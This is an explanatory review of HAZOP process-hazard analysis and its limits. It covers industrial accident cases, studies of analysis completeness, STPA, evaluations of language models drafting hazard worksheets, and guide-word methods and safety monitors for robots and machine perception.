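T2 belongs in the first row as well as the second, since the company apparently never held its HAZOP study. None of the four accidents is a pure example of a HAZOP team that did its work properly but lacked a chemical fact. Torrance is the closest. The analysts there had found the right hazard, but the company bought the wrong detector because of a mistake about combustion, the belief that stray hydrocarbons would always bring carbon monoxide with them.

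For the same reason, a HAZOP doesn't necessarily prevent the second failure. T2's two owners had not worked with reactive chemicals before. If they had run a HAZOP by themselves, they would have reached "more temperature" in the first hour, but they might well have written "batch spoils" as the consequence. The study helps only if someone in the room admits that the consequence is unknown and asks for a test.

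The third failure was the easiest to prevent. Haugen and Rausand don't include standby among the plant states they tell teams to consider, which may explain how a team could follow good advice and still miss it. If the leader had added standby to the agenda, the team would have had to ask what kept the oil and the air apart when the unit was idle.

At Torrance, operators also obeyed a limit that was wrong, a fault the table leaves out. This may be worse than having no limit. Without a figure, the staff might have asked an engineer how far they could cut the steam. The written minimum seemed to settle the question, even for the operator who doubted it. That morning a manager wrote in their notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the variance?" The leak did invalidate it, but the work continued.

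### What four accidents can't show

All four cases are famous because they ended badly. If a HAZOP team somewhere recognized the danger of a cold vessel in 1995 and the company added a shutdown rule, there was no accident for a Royal Commission to investigate. The four cases therefore can't show how often HAZOP studies prevent disasters, or how often plants without one run safely for decades.

Counting more accidents wouldn't show whether HAZOP studies help. An earlier CSB study found 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, with 108 deaths. That is enough to show a serious problem, but a researcher would also need to know how many similar plants had no accident, and which of them had done a HAZOP study.

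At Longford, Esso had studied Gas Plants 2 and 3 but not Gas Plant 1, where the explosion happened. Three plants are too few to prove that the missing study led to the explosion, and they may have differed in other ways. Esso may also have postponed the study of Gas Plant 1 for reasons that made an accident there more likely anyway.

A long run without an explosion is also poor evidence that a plant's limits are adequate. T2 made 174 batches before the one that destroyed the plant. A few early batches went badly, but for most of those nearly four years, anyone who judged the limits by results would have thought them adequate.

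Investigators' statements about what a study would have found also need some caution, because investigators know which deviation mattered, whereas a HAZOP team has to pick it out from hundreds of rows. CSB's "likely" about T2 and Exxon's "might" about Longford seem about right. People giving evidence also have their own purposes. In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (2003), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins found that the parties at the Royal Commission were quite selective about which causes they stressed. Some chose causes that suited their own interests, some chose causes that would help prevent another accident, and some chose causes that bore on legal liability. Investigators who want to prevent accidents will naturally dwell on a missing study, because a company can easily correct that.

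The accidents show how an untested temperature, a forgotten standby state or an unexplained number in a procedure can lead to an explosion. They are weaker evidence of how often a competent team would catch such problems. Measuring that requires checking finished worksheets against hazards identified independently.

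## How much does a HAZOP study miss?

Few researchers have checked HAZOP worksheets against hazards found in other ways. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, Suokas (1988) wrote that people often called safety analyses incomplete without a sound basis, because hardly anybody had tested the methods scientifically. The paper proposed three measures. Reliability is whether separate analysts studying the same plant find the same things. Coverage is how much of what other methods find a given method also finds. Validity is how many of the factors behind real accidents the method would have identified.

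An earlier dissertation, Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tried all three tests on HAZOP and on a method for studying work tasks. Both methods produced a lot of valuable information but had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed the gaps partly to the way the methods search. Guide words prompt people to think of causes but don't guarantee that they will think of the right one, whereas an algorithm would work through every possibility it had been given.

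### Checking the methods against real incidents

The clearest numbers come from Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from an accident databank. For each incident, they judged which contributing factors an analyst would have identified by applying HAZOP or one of three other methods to the whole plant.

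Overall, the methods scored 0.55 out of 1. They did best on physical factors (0.66), worse on human ones (0.49), and worst on management and information (0.33). The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state.

These scores combine all four methods, so HAZOP's own score could be higher or lower. They are also judgements made with hindsight, so a real team might well do worse.

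Suokas and Pyy counted contributing factors, so their 0.55 doesn't mean that a plant lacks nearly half the limits it needs. A limit can protect against a factor the study missed. The imaginary reactor's temperature trip, for example, acts whatever caused the overheating.

*Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than 30 years of using software to generate HAZOP results, including several full-scale validation studies. Adding the software to a manual study significantly improved its quality and saved a limited amount of effort. The manual studies must therefore have missed something, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from new hazards and how much from better records. Taylor had also spent decades working on the technique, and so was not a neutral judge of it.

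Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, is much more confident. It says a good HAZOP will find most accident scenarios and nearly all the major ones. Its conditions are demanding: an experienced leader, expert members from the unit, up-to-date drawings and procedures, and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation. When a study has missed a scenario, the consultancy says, it is usually because the client didn't agree to study start-up or a similar mode.

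The consultancy's estimate and the Finnish figures could both be true, because a team can find a major release without finding every maintenance error that might lead to it. But the consultancy sells HAZOP studies, and hindsight makes an accident easier to find in an old worksheet, so its list of conditions is probably more useful than its estimate.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same large ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser works. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results. The teams shared documents, a site visit and the answers to each other's questions, and they agreed on some assumptions.

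Each team chose its own way of finding hazards. Some methods, including HAZOP, started from deviations and failures. Others traced an accident back to its causes or used checklists of possible releases. The trial therefore shows how repeatable hazard identification is in general, but it can't be used to assess HAZOP separately.

All seven teams found the most important hazardous events, but their scenarios differed "substantially in detail", including which variable goes wrong and what stops it. The results are therefore more reassuring for someone who wants to know whether ammonia could escape than for someone setting limits.

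The teams disagreed far more about how often the accidents would happen. Six gave numerical frequencies for the same set of events. The table converts four of these into years.

| Event | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 |
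| Major leak from the feed pipe | Once in 4,800 years | Once in 200,000 years | 42 |
| One of the ten pressurised tanks ruptures | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 2 million years | 26 |

Some of the gap came from basic assumptions. One team considered 10 metres of a feed pipe, while another considered 1,000 metres of the same pipe. Estimates of how many pressurised tanks were in use at once ranged from one to three.

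The six teams did agree that a catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely event on the list, but the seventh team put it among the most likely. That team counted how many independent faults would have to coincide, instead of estimating frequencies, and decided that one or two would be enough for the truck. It also put the ship's arm among the least likely events, while four of the other six had it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues say that counting barriers isn't enough without also judging how good each one is.

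A team's estimate of how often a cause occurs affects how reliable a trip must be. Suppose two teams start from the same row of a HAZOP worksheet. One team's estimate leads to a trip that must reduce the risk by a factor of 10, which needs no SIL. If the other team's estimate is 26 times higher, the smallest ratio in the table, that team would ask for a factor of 260 and specify SIL 2.

### Why teams miss scenarios

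In a 2015 critique of HAZOP, Paul Baybutt described weaknesses in the team, the design intent, and the parameters and guide words, and showed that people had raised many of them for decades. If the design intent is incomplete, the study can miss deviations from the start, because the team can only vary what somebody has described. Primatech points out that there is no universal standard for what a design intent should contain, and that some of its aspects are subtle. Reactive chemistry is particularly easy to leave out, so the team needs somebody who knows it.

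Because a HAZOP divides the plant into nodes and studies them one at a time, the team can also miss an accident that needs a cause in each of two nodes. At Torrance, for example, a leaking heat exchanger raised the pressure that steam in another part of the unit had to hold back.

Different leaders can also divide the same plant into different nodes. Primatech expects equivalent results from alternative divisions but says this "has not been proven empirically". A trial would be easy to design but expensive. Two comparable teams would study the same drawings, one with small nodes and the other with large ones, and somebody else would compare their lists.

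A HAZOP team can't examine every combination of failures because there are too many. Suppose a plant has 40 nodes, each with the 56 pairs of guide word and parameter in the earlier example. The team then has 2,240 cases to check, which is tedious but possible. Those cases form about 2.5 million pairs, and checking each pair for one minute would take nearly five years without a break. Teams therefore consider one deviation at a time and rely on somebody to notice the dangerous combinations.

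Working through even 2,240 squares will tire a team. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies after Britain introduced new safety rules in 1992. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, they note that a HAZOP study gives the team several chances to find the same scenario, under different guide words or in neighbouring nodes, so a team that misses it once may catch it later. But the repetition also makes meetings dull, and bored people propose fewer causes.

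The companies had no common way of dealing with fatigue. Some set or advised a limit on session length, some left it to the leader, and some did nothing. Published advice varies too. Primatech describes sessions of three to six hours with breaks as typical, while Haugen and Rausand advise no more than two hours.

A HAZOP study can also miss hazards because people who have run a plant together for years may share the same wrong belief about it. Primatech suggests asking one member to act as devil's advocate and adding a senior engineer who has never worked on the process. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that a "check the box" mentality persists even though reviews don't recognise every hazard. An outsider will help only if the rest of the team is willing to reconsider worksheet rows it thinks are finished.

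### What a gap looks like on the worksheet

If nobody lists a deviation, it gets no limit, and the worksheet doesn't show the omission. Some of the offshore companies recorded only deviations that led to an action. Others also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and others made an entry for every guide word. When a worksheet includes only deviations that led to an action, a missing row could mean that the deviation was harmless, that a safeguard already covered it, or that the team never discussed it.

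Rushton and colleagues prefer fuller records, partly because engineers can then compare them with the design of the alarms and relief valves. They add that a full worksheet isn't necessarily a good one. If the reactor team had left out stirring but filled in every guide word for every other parameter, the worksheet would look complete because it would have no stirring column to leave blank.

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), Taylor tested a risk analysis while a chemical plant was being built and operated. Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A HAZOP worksheet shows only the types they have found, so to identify the rest they need another source, such as a different method, another team or plant records. Suokas and Pyy likewise recommend collecting operating experience to supplement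 design-stage analyses.

Operating experience mostly reveals frequent problems, though. According to Rushton and colleagues, even about fifteen years of satisfactory operation wouldn't prove a trip was good enough.

### STPA as a second method

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands instead of deviations in parameters. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each dangerous case leads to a constraint on the controller. The method grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents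 in complex, software-heavy systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that every component may be working as designed in such accidents.

The imaginary reactor shows how the two methods could find different hazards. The earlier worksheet called for the feed to stop automatically when the stirrer stops. Suppose the software also restarts the feed as soon as the stirrer turns again. No equipment has failed, but fresh reactant now enters the vessel just as the feed that had built up there starts to react. The HAZOP worksheet had a row for "no stirring" but none for the restart. An STPA analyst would ask when the command "resume feed" is unsafe and would probably find this hazard quickly.

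STPA could miss hazards too. The guide word "as well as" prompted the HAZOP team to consider water in a tanker delivery. An STPA analyst would find this hazard only if the control structure included the decision to accept a delivery. One invented reactor isn't enough to show which method finds more hazards in practice, but it suggests that a plant with a lot of software would benefit from both.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other old methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, agree that HAZOP can't guarantee completeness, and say that only a system approach can provide it. The criticism of HAZOP is fair, but the claim for the system approach seems too strong. People draw the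 control structure that it analyses, and they can leave out a controller just as a HAZOP team can leave out a parameter. A fair test would give the same plant to separate teams using each method, then compare the hazards each team listed with what later went wrong.

### Language models as analysts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt to four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Each produced whole worksheets, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts.

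All four models scored above 86% on similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can use the right vocabulary and still connect a cause to the wrong consequence, so similarity is a poor guide to whether an engineer could use it. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, someone would have to pick out the 13 or so valid scenarios from the rest.

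The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so checking the worksheets is the main expense. The safeguards the models proposed were also heavily skewed towards procedures, such as instructions to operators. These may be sensible, but they leave a plant with too few alarms and trips, which are the safeguards that need settings.

Studies of language models doing STPA have reached similar conclusions. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. They found it potentially inadequate without human intervention, though they thought it might outperform experts if people carefully designed how they worked with it. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when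 the models did the analysis alone.

Most of those models are now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on a related analysis from the car industry. Its benchmark has 3,000 cases from real engineering projects, all about cars producing unintended drive force. The model describes the hazard and the people at risk, then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. A table in the car industry's safety standard converts those ratings into a risk class, much like a SIL.

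The models identified the people at risk very well, mostly scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at assigning the risk class, where the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time. That rate isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but it suggests that the task isn't hopelessly subjective.

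Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk badly. Their results suggest that the descriptions were weak too. The best score for whether the chain of events was right for the given scenario was only 0.20. The models also often left out important details of the situation, which would be like ignoring much of the design intent in a HAZOP.

With worked examples alone, the nine models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. They made this dangerous error in 41.0% of such cases when they also had to explain their reasoning.

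Explaining did help with one number, the time a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, which is the car industry's counterpart to process safety time. The average error fell by 7% to 48% for eight of the nine models and rose slightly for GPT-5.5. The same prompt could therefore improve one input to a limit and make another worse.

### How people and models might work together

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that having engineers correct a worksheet drafted by a model could make the analysis worse than using no model at all. The draft frames the discussion, so engineers look for more hazards of the kind it already lists. They spend their time checking the draft instead of searching for hazards it missed. When they do find one, they doubt it because the model didn't find it. Managers see that a draft takes only minutes and shorten the schedule.

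Siddique treats these effects as multiplying. With invented figures, suppose engineers working alone find 70% of the hazards, a model alone finds 40%, and each of the four effects leaves engineers with 80% of what they would otherwise have found:

```
engineers after reading the draft = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.29
draft and engineers together      = 1 − (0.60 × 0.71)                = 0.57
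both working separately           = 1 − (0.60 × 0.30)                = 0.82
```

The last two lines assume that the engineers and the model miss different hazards independently. With these figures, reading the draft first cuts the total share of hazards found from 70% to 57%, while working separately and merging the lists raises it to 82%. But if each effect left engineers finding 95% of what they otherwise would, instead of 80%, the draft would help a little, bringing the total to 74%. The argument depends on how strong the effects are, which Siddique modelled but did not test experimentally. The claim that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking is also an estimate.

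The closest evidence Siddique cites comes from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result makes the concern reasonable. As an easy precaution, a HAZOP team can finish a node before asking the model what the team missed, which is one of the arrangements Siddique describes.

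Tetteh and colleagues try to improve the draft itself. Their tool has a language model carry out STPA under written principles, including one that every constraint must be measurable. "The system should be safe", for example, fails because nobody could test it. For each command in the control structure, the tool creates a blank for every type of unsafe command, and the model must fill it by either describing a danger or explaining why there is none. Software then checks the result for faults such as vague wording and made-up confidence. If it finds errors, the tool won't produce a PDF unless an engineer gives a reason for overriding the check.

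The researchers also applied STPA to the tool to work out what rules it needed. In 20 adversarial tests, the principles for writing the analysis raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The score measures how well the output follows good practice, so it doesn't show what share of real hazards the tool finds.

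The blanks are an improvement over a worksheet in which nothing shows that a row is missing. However, the model draws the control structure freely before the tool creates the blanks, so a controller that the model omits gets none. The check for measurable constraints has a similar weakness. It would reject "keep the reactor cool" but accept both "trip at 147 °C" and "trip at 155 °C", although only the 147 °C trip leaves enough margin for the reactor to stop heating.

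## Have guide words produced limits for robots and machine learning?

Software has no flow, pressure or temperature, so a team running a HAZOP study on it needs other parameters and sometimes other guide words. Engineers worked out a suitable vocabulary in the 1990s. Since then, guide words have led to working rules for several robots, but mostly to test cases and requirements for machine learning.

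### Guide words for software

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-58 covered HAZOP studies of systems that contain programmable electronics. It kept the plant guide words and suggested what each could mean on a software diagram. When one program sends data to another, for instance, "no" means nothing arrives, and "more" could mean too much data or data that arrives too fast.

Researchers at the University of York developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method that replaces the guide words used for process plants with five ways a piece of information can go wrong. The table applies them to an imaginary delivery robot whose navigation program sends a speed command to the wheels ten times a second.

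| Guide word | Example | Limit it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command arrives | Stop the wheels after 0.3 seconds without a command |
| Commission | The program orders the robot to move while someone is loading it | Yes/no: no movement while the lid is open |
| Early | The robot sets off before the lid has locked | Yes/no: lid locked first, then move |
| Late | The order to stop arrives after the robot has reached the kerb | Maximum delay for a message |
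| Wrong value | The program orders 20 m/s, or 2 m/s where 1 m/s would be right | Maximum speed, which catches only the first error |

These limits are a mix of numbers and yes/no conditions, like those for the imaginary reactor, but several of the numbers are times. The last row is the hardest. The York researchers distinguished coarse errors, which the receiving program can recognise, from subtle ones, which it can't. For a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, a range check would reject a value of 20 m/s but accept 2 m/s on a crowded pavement, because that is an ordinary speed for the robot. To catch the subtle error, the robot needs a second source of information, such as a separate sensor that detects people.

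### Guide words on a diagram of the robot's task

LAAS, a Toulouse laboratory of the French research agency CNRS, has made the fullest attempt to derive limits from guide words. Its method, HAZOP-UML, replaces the plant's piping diagram with diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to show what a system does and in what order. Guiochet (2016) wanted a method that works at the very beginning of development and covers the robot's contact with people as well as its own faults.

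The analysts apply guide words to the elements of these diagrams. *Document des cas d'utilisation* (Larré, Cabrera Castillos and Guiochet, 2017), a specification for the supporting software, lists separate guide words for use cases (the robot's tasks), messages between the robot and its user, and the robot's possible states. Each attribute of a message, such as its timing or content, has its own guide words.

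One of the robots that LAAS studied was a factory assistant from the German company Kuka. It has a mobile platform and a jointed arm, and it carries open boxes of parts around a floor that it shares with workers. The slide set *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) shows three rows from the robot's worksheet, for the task of taking a box from a shelf. The rows are shortened here.

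| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot presents the gripper to the user | Later (timing) | The user is no longer paying attention | Gripper hits the user | Serious |
| Robot calculates the arm's path home | No (order) | Robot calculates no path | None, because the task stops | None |
| Robot calculates the arm's path home | No (content) | The path ignores the need to keep the box level | Parts fall on someone | Moderate |

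The whole worksheet had 100 rows with a severity above zero. The team reduced these to 13 safety invariants, conditions that must always hold for the robot to avoid a given hazard.

A second robot shows how much a team has to discard along the way. The French company Sterela was developing it to measure the brightness of airport runway lights, a job that people otherwise do between about 1 and 4 am. The robot drives along the runway at night with a light sensor sticking out from one side, while an operator supervises from the end of the runway and can't see it. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis, gives the numbers at each stage:

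```
1,623 deviations
  --> 226 that the analysts could interpret
  --> 97 with some severity
  --> 10 hazards
  --> 4 safety invariants
```

Only about 6% of the deviations had any harmful effect, so most of the work was ruling out harmless ones. Five of the ten hazards led to rules for the people running the airport, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check. A sixth, debris falling off the robot, was left to its mechanical design, and the other four were assigned to an automatic safety monitor.

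One of the four is easy to trace to the guide word "other than". The analysts applied it to the step in which the operator loads a map and got "the wrong map", which might lead the robot to plan a route through a forbidden part of the airfield. In the worksheet, they recommend marking the forbidden zones on the ground and monitoring the robot's distance from them. The resulting invariant is that the robot must not enter a forbidden zone. Applying the guide word therefore produced the variable to limit (distance), the direction of the limit (a minimum) and the reason for it.

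Getting from hazard to invariant was harder in other cases. Masson says that no defined method exists when the monitor can't observe the hazard directly, so the step depends on the analyst's expertise. For example, Sterela first planned for the robot to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The analysis showed that this would mean certifying the navigation, the battery and everything else the drive relied on. The researchers suggested that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator can do this only if they know where the robot is, so the invariant became that the robot must not move while communication is down.

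LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* (2024), a web page about the same robot, gives a different version, which forbids the robot to "travel a long distance" without communication. Somebody would have to set that distance, whereas the stricter version doesn't need one. The page also lists five invariants instead of four, adding that the robot must not fall.

### Turning an invariant into a rule

An invariant describes what must never happen, but the monitor also needs a criterion for when to act. LAAS's SMOF framework, the subject of the slides, supplies that criterion. The monitor is a separate device with its own sensors and means of intervening, such as the brakes. It is independent of the main control software, so it should still work if that software fails.

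*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example in which harm becomes inevitable if a robot exceeds 3 m/s. The invariant is that its speed must not exceed 3 m/s, and the rule is to apply the emergency brake above 2 m/s. In the terms used for the reactor, 3 m/s is the safe limit, 2 m/s is the trip point and the margin is 1 m/s. Speeds inside the margin are "warning states", and speeds above the safe limit are "catastrophic states", which the framework treats as irreversible.

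A worst-case analysis sets the size of the margin. According to Masson, the margin has to allow for the robot's dynamics and for the time the monitor takes to detect the problem and react, much like the plant's trip formula. If the robot can gain 2 m/s every second, a margin of 1 m/s gives the brakes half a second to take effect. There is no separate alarm point, since no operator could respond that quickly.

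Unlike the plant formula, the framework has no term for sensor error. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and leave it to other engineers to get them close to perfect. If the speed sensor read 0.2 m/s low, the real margin would be 0.8 m/s and the brakes would have 0.4 seconds.

With one variable and one set of brakes, the rule is obvious. With several of each it isn't, so SMOF uses a model checker, a program that examines every state that a simplified model of the robot can reach. The engineer describes the variables, the catastrophic states and the available interventions. The software then tries combinations of interventions in the warning states and keeps those that pass two tests:

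```
Safety:          AG (not catastrophic)
Permissiveness:  AG (EF s), for every state s that is not catastrophic
```

In a branch of logic that deals with possible futures, AG means "always, whatever happens" and EF means "it is possible to reach". The first test therefore requires that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state. The second requires that, from any state it reaches, the robot can get to every other acceptable state.

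The second test is necessary because a robot with its brakes permanently on would pass the first. Plants have the same conflict between safety and usefulness, as when the reactor's alarm point fell inside its normal range. SMOF includes this conflict in its calculation, but the HAZOP worksheet has no column for it.

### The arm and the moving platform

One of the factory robot's 13 invariants concerns the arm. The platform avoids collisions by measuring the distance from its base to nearby obstacles. If the arm is sticking out beyond the base, it could hit a person whom the base would miss. The arm must therefore stay folded while the platform is moving, although Machin and colleagues tolerate very slow movement. They write the invariant like this, where V0 is the speed above which the arm must be folded:

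```
arm is folded   OR   speed < V0
```

The monitor classifies the arm as folded or extended and the speed as low, within a margin m below V0, or too high. That gives six states, and the table shows the rule that the model checker produced.

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below V0 − m | Safe | Safe |
| From V0 − m up to V0 | Lock the arm | Brake |
| V0 or above | Lock the arm | Catastrophic |

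If the arm is out and the robot speeds up, the brakes act before the robot reaches V0. If the arm is in and the robot is already moving fast, the monitor prevents the arm from extending. The robot can still drive fast with its arm folded and use its arm when slow or stationary. It loses only the ability to keep travelling at a speed within the margin while its arm is out.

Masson also describes a version of the design without the arm lock, in which the monitor has only the brakes. It must then brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even with the arm folded, because a robot that got past V0 could extend its arm at any moment. This rule is safe, but it prevents the robot from ever exceeding V0. If the factory never needs a higher speed, the brakes alone are enough. Otherwise, the robot needs a reliable arm lock, and Masson warns that such additions can be expensive.

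Rules like these are easy to get wrong. One slide by Masson and colleagues swaps the two interventions, so the monitor locks the arm when it is already extended and brakes when the arm is folded. This looks like a labelling error, because the same slide says the lock works only on a folded arm. On a real robot, the printed rule would let the platform speed up with its arm extended. The 2014 method includes a check that would catch this error, since it rejects any rule that uses an intervention in a state where it can't work.

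### Where the thresholds came from

The rule for the arm contains two numbers, V0 and the margin, but the publications give a value for neither. They explain V0 only by saying that very slow movement is acceptable. In one slide, the invariant has no threshold and forbids the arm to extend while the platform moves. The threshold was added because somebody judged that a slow collision would do little harm. To choose a value, an engineer would need to know how hard the arm could hit a person without injuring them, and guide words don't provide that information.

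The model checker does not set the value of V0 either. The steps in its model have no fixed length in seconds, and the model assumes that the brakes work in time. Machin and colleagues say this depends on assumptions about factors such as the steepest slope and the strongest pull from the motors. The rule would pass both tests whether V0 was 0.1 m/s or 10 m/s. The proof shows that the rule is correct if the threshold and margin are sensible, but someone has to establish separately that they are.

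Masson reports that Sterela calculated the distance at which the runway robot must stop for a tall obstacle. The thesis doesn't give the value but explains what it depends on. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot works, so the fastest thing that could approach is a pedestrian at about 5 km/h.

The distance at which the robot must start braking depends heavily on the operating rule about vehicles, as an example with an invented stopping time shows. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.4 m/s, the top speed at which its sensor passes over the lights, and brakes steadily to a halt in one second. It covers 0.7 metres in that second and the pedestrian covers 1.4, so the robot has to start braking at least 2.1 metres away. If a service vehicle could approach at 30 km/h, it would cover 8.3 metres in that second, and the robot would have to start braking at least 9 metres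 away. The 2.1-metre limit would therefore become unsafe if someone later relaxed the rule about vehicles, even if the robot had not changed.

Some variables have no margin. The monitor detects only whether the arm is folded or extended, so it cannot act when the arm is nearly extended. The rule works because speed does have a margin and the lock engages while the arm is still folded. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) sets out when a margin exists and proposes an alternative for cases without one, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

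### When no acceptable rule existed

In several cases the model checker found no rule that was both safe and useful. For example, the factory robot sometimes carries boxes that could slide off its platform if it went too fast, so the invariant was a lower speed limit whenever a box was on board. The monitor could brake, but it could not control whether a box appeared. The only safe rule was therefore to keep to the lower limit even when the robot was empty.

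Machin and colleagues solved this by assuming that only the robot's arm ever puts a box on the platform. The monitor could then watch the gripper for warning that a box was coming, and the software found 32 acceptable rules. They admit that none of these rules covers a worker who ignores the instructions and puts a box there by hand, which seems quite likely on a busy factory floor. The model checker's result holds only for a factory where everybody follows the instructions.

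Another invariant said that the robot must not tilt a box beyond a certain angle, because parts could fall out. Here there wasn't even a safe rule. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted too far. The engineers considered two solutions:

- They could weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area. Kuka's engineers considered falling parts less dangerous there because they would not fall far.
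- They could let the monitor lock the gripper open while it was tilted, which kept the original invariant but required more equipment.

The runway robot's collision rule needed the most work. To measure a light, the robot has to hold its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above it without hitting it. When the only available intervention was an emergency stop, the safe rule was to halt whenever anything came near, which prevented the robot from measuring any lights. The team added a third laser scanner, which can tell a low object such as a light from a tall one such as a person. They also added an intervention that prevents the robot from turning towards the lights. Under the final rule, the robot stops for tall objects and its turning is restricted near low ones.

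The software didn't find that rule for the realistic version of the problem, which had 94 warning states. A thorough search would have taken too long, and a faster one finished in four minutes without a solution. The engineers wrote the rule themselves, based on a simpler model with 16 warning states, and the model checker confirmed that the rule passed both tests.

The only intervention for the prohibited zone was a complete stop, so a robot that gets too close halts and stays there until a person moves it. They accepted that this makes the robot less useful, which is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping it off an active runway.

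These cases suggest that, besides setting thresholds, the method can help a team find limits that its design cannot enforce. A HAZOP worksheet for the tilted box would probably have listed "limit the tilt angle", and everyone might have accepted that. Model checking showed that the monitor had no way to enforce the limit. A team that discovers this on paper can still add a scanner or a lock to the design.

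The evidence for SMOF consists of case studies, which count as successes if SMOF finds a safe and permissive rule in a model. They don't show that monitored robots injure fewer people. The methods have had some practical use, though. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* adds a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn to the other two. LAAS-CNRS no longer supports the HAZOP-UML software but says that Sterela has adopted the method.

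### Guide words for what a machine perceives

All these rules depend on the monitor detecting what is there. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen over, because it failed to detect him. A minimum distance from obstacles can't prevent a collision with an obstacle the robot hasn't detected. In SHARD's terms, this error is an omission, which the monitor can't distinguish from an empty path.

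Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, wrote guide words for this kind of failure. Their unmanned vehicle follows a road-maintenance lorry along the hard shoulder of a German motorway to protect the workers from crashes. They found that the standard HAZOP guide words didn't fit the vehicle's tasks, so they divided the tasks into perception, planning and action and wrote a separate list for each. The perception list includes "nonexistent", "erroneous" and "too small", and the planning list includes "conflicting" and "physically not possible".

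For example, applying the guide word "physically not possible" to "turn rate" gives a planned path with a bend that the vehicle can't follow. This deviation assumes a limit, the vehicle's maximum turn rate, which its engineers have to supply. A program could check every planned path against that limit.

Bagschik and colleagues then used a database to combine each malfunction with the possible surroundings, such as the road markings, the weather and whatever was on the hard shoulder, because failing to detect an object matters only when an object is there. They deliberately kept the descriptions coarse. For example, they described the vehicle's own speed only as zero, 10 or 80 km/h. A very detailed scene is less likely to occur, so describing scenes too finely could lower the risk rating for the same danger.

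The output was a list of dangerous scenes for experts to assess. It contained no limits, and it left out combinations of two failures.

*CV-HAZOP* (2015), by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applied guide words to computer vision. The researchers took a general model of how a camera system perceives a scene and looked for deviations that would make perception harder. A stereo vision program, for example, judges distance by matching points between two images. Applying "no" to surface texture would give a blank wall, which offers few points to match. They published a checklist of more than 900 hazards.

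The researchers used the checklist to see which hazards were present in two popular sets of test images. They also compared six stereo-vision programs and found that they did worse on the hazards than on average. The output is a set of test conditions. A developer who finds that a program fails in front of blank walls can collect more pictures of blank walls or keep the robot away from them. Keeping the robot away would be an operating limit, but the checklist leaves that decision to the developer.

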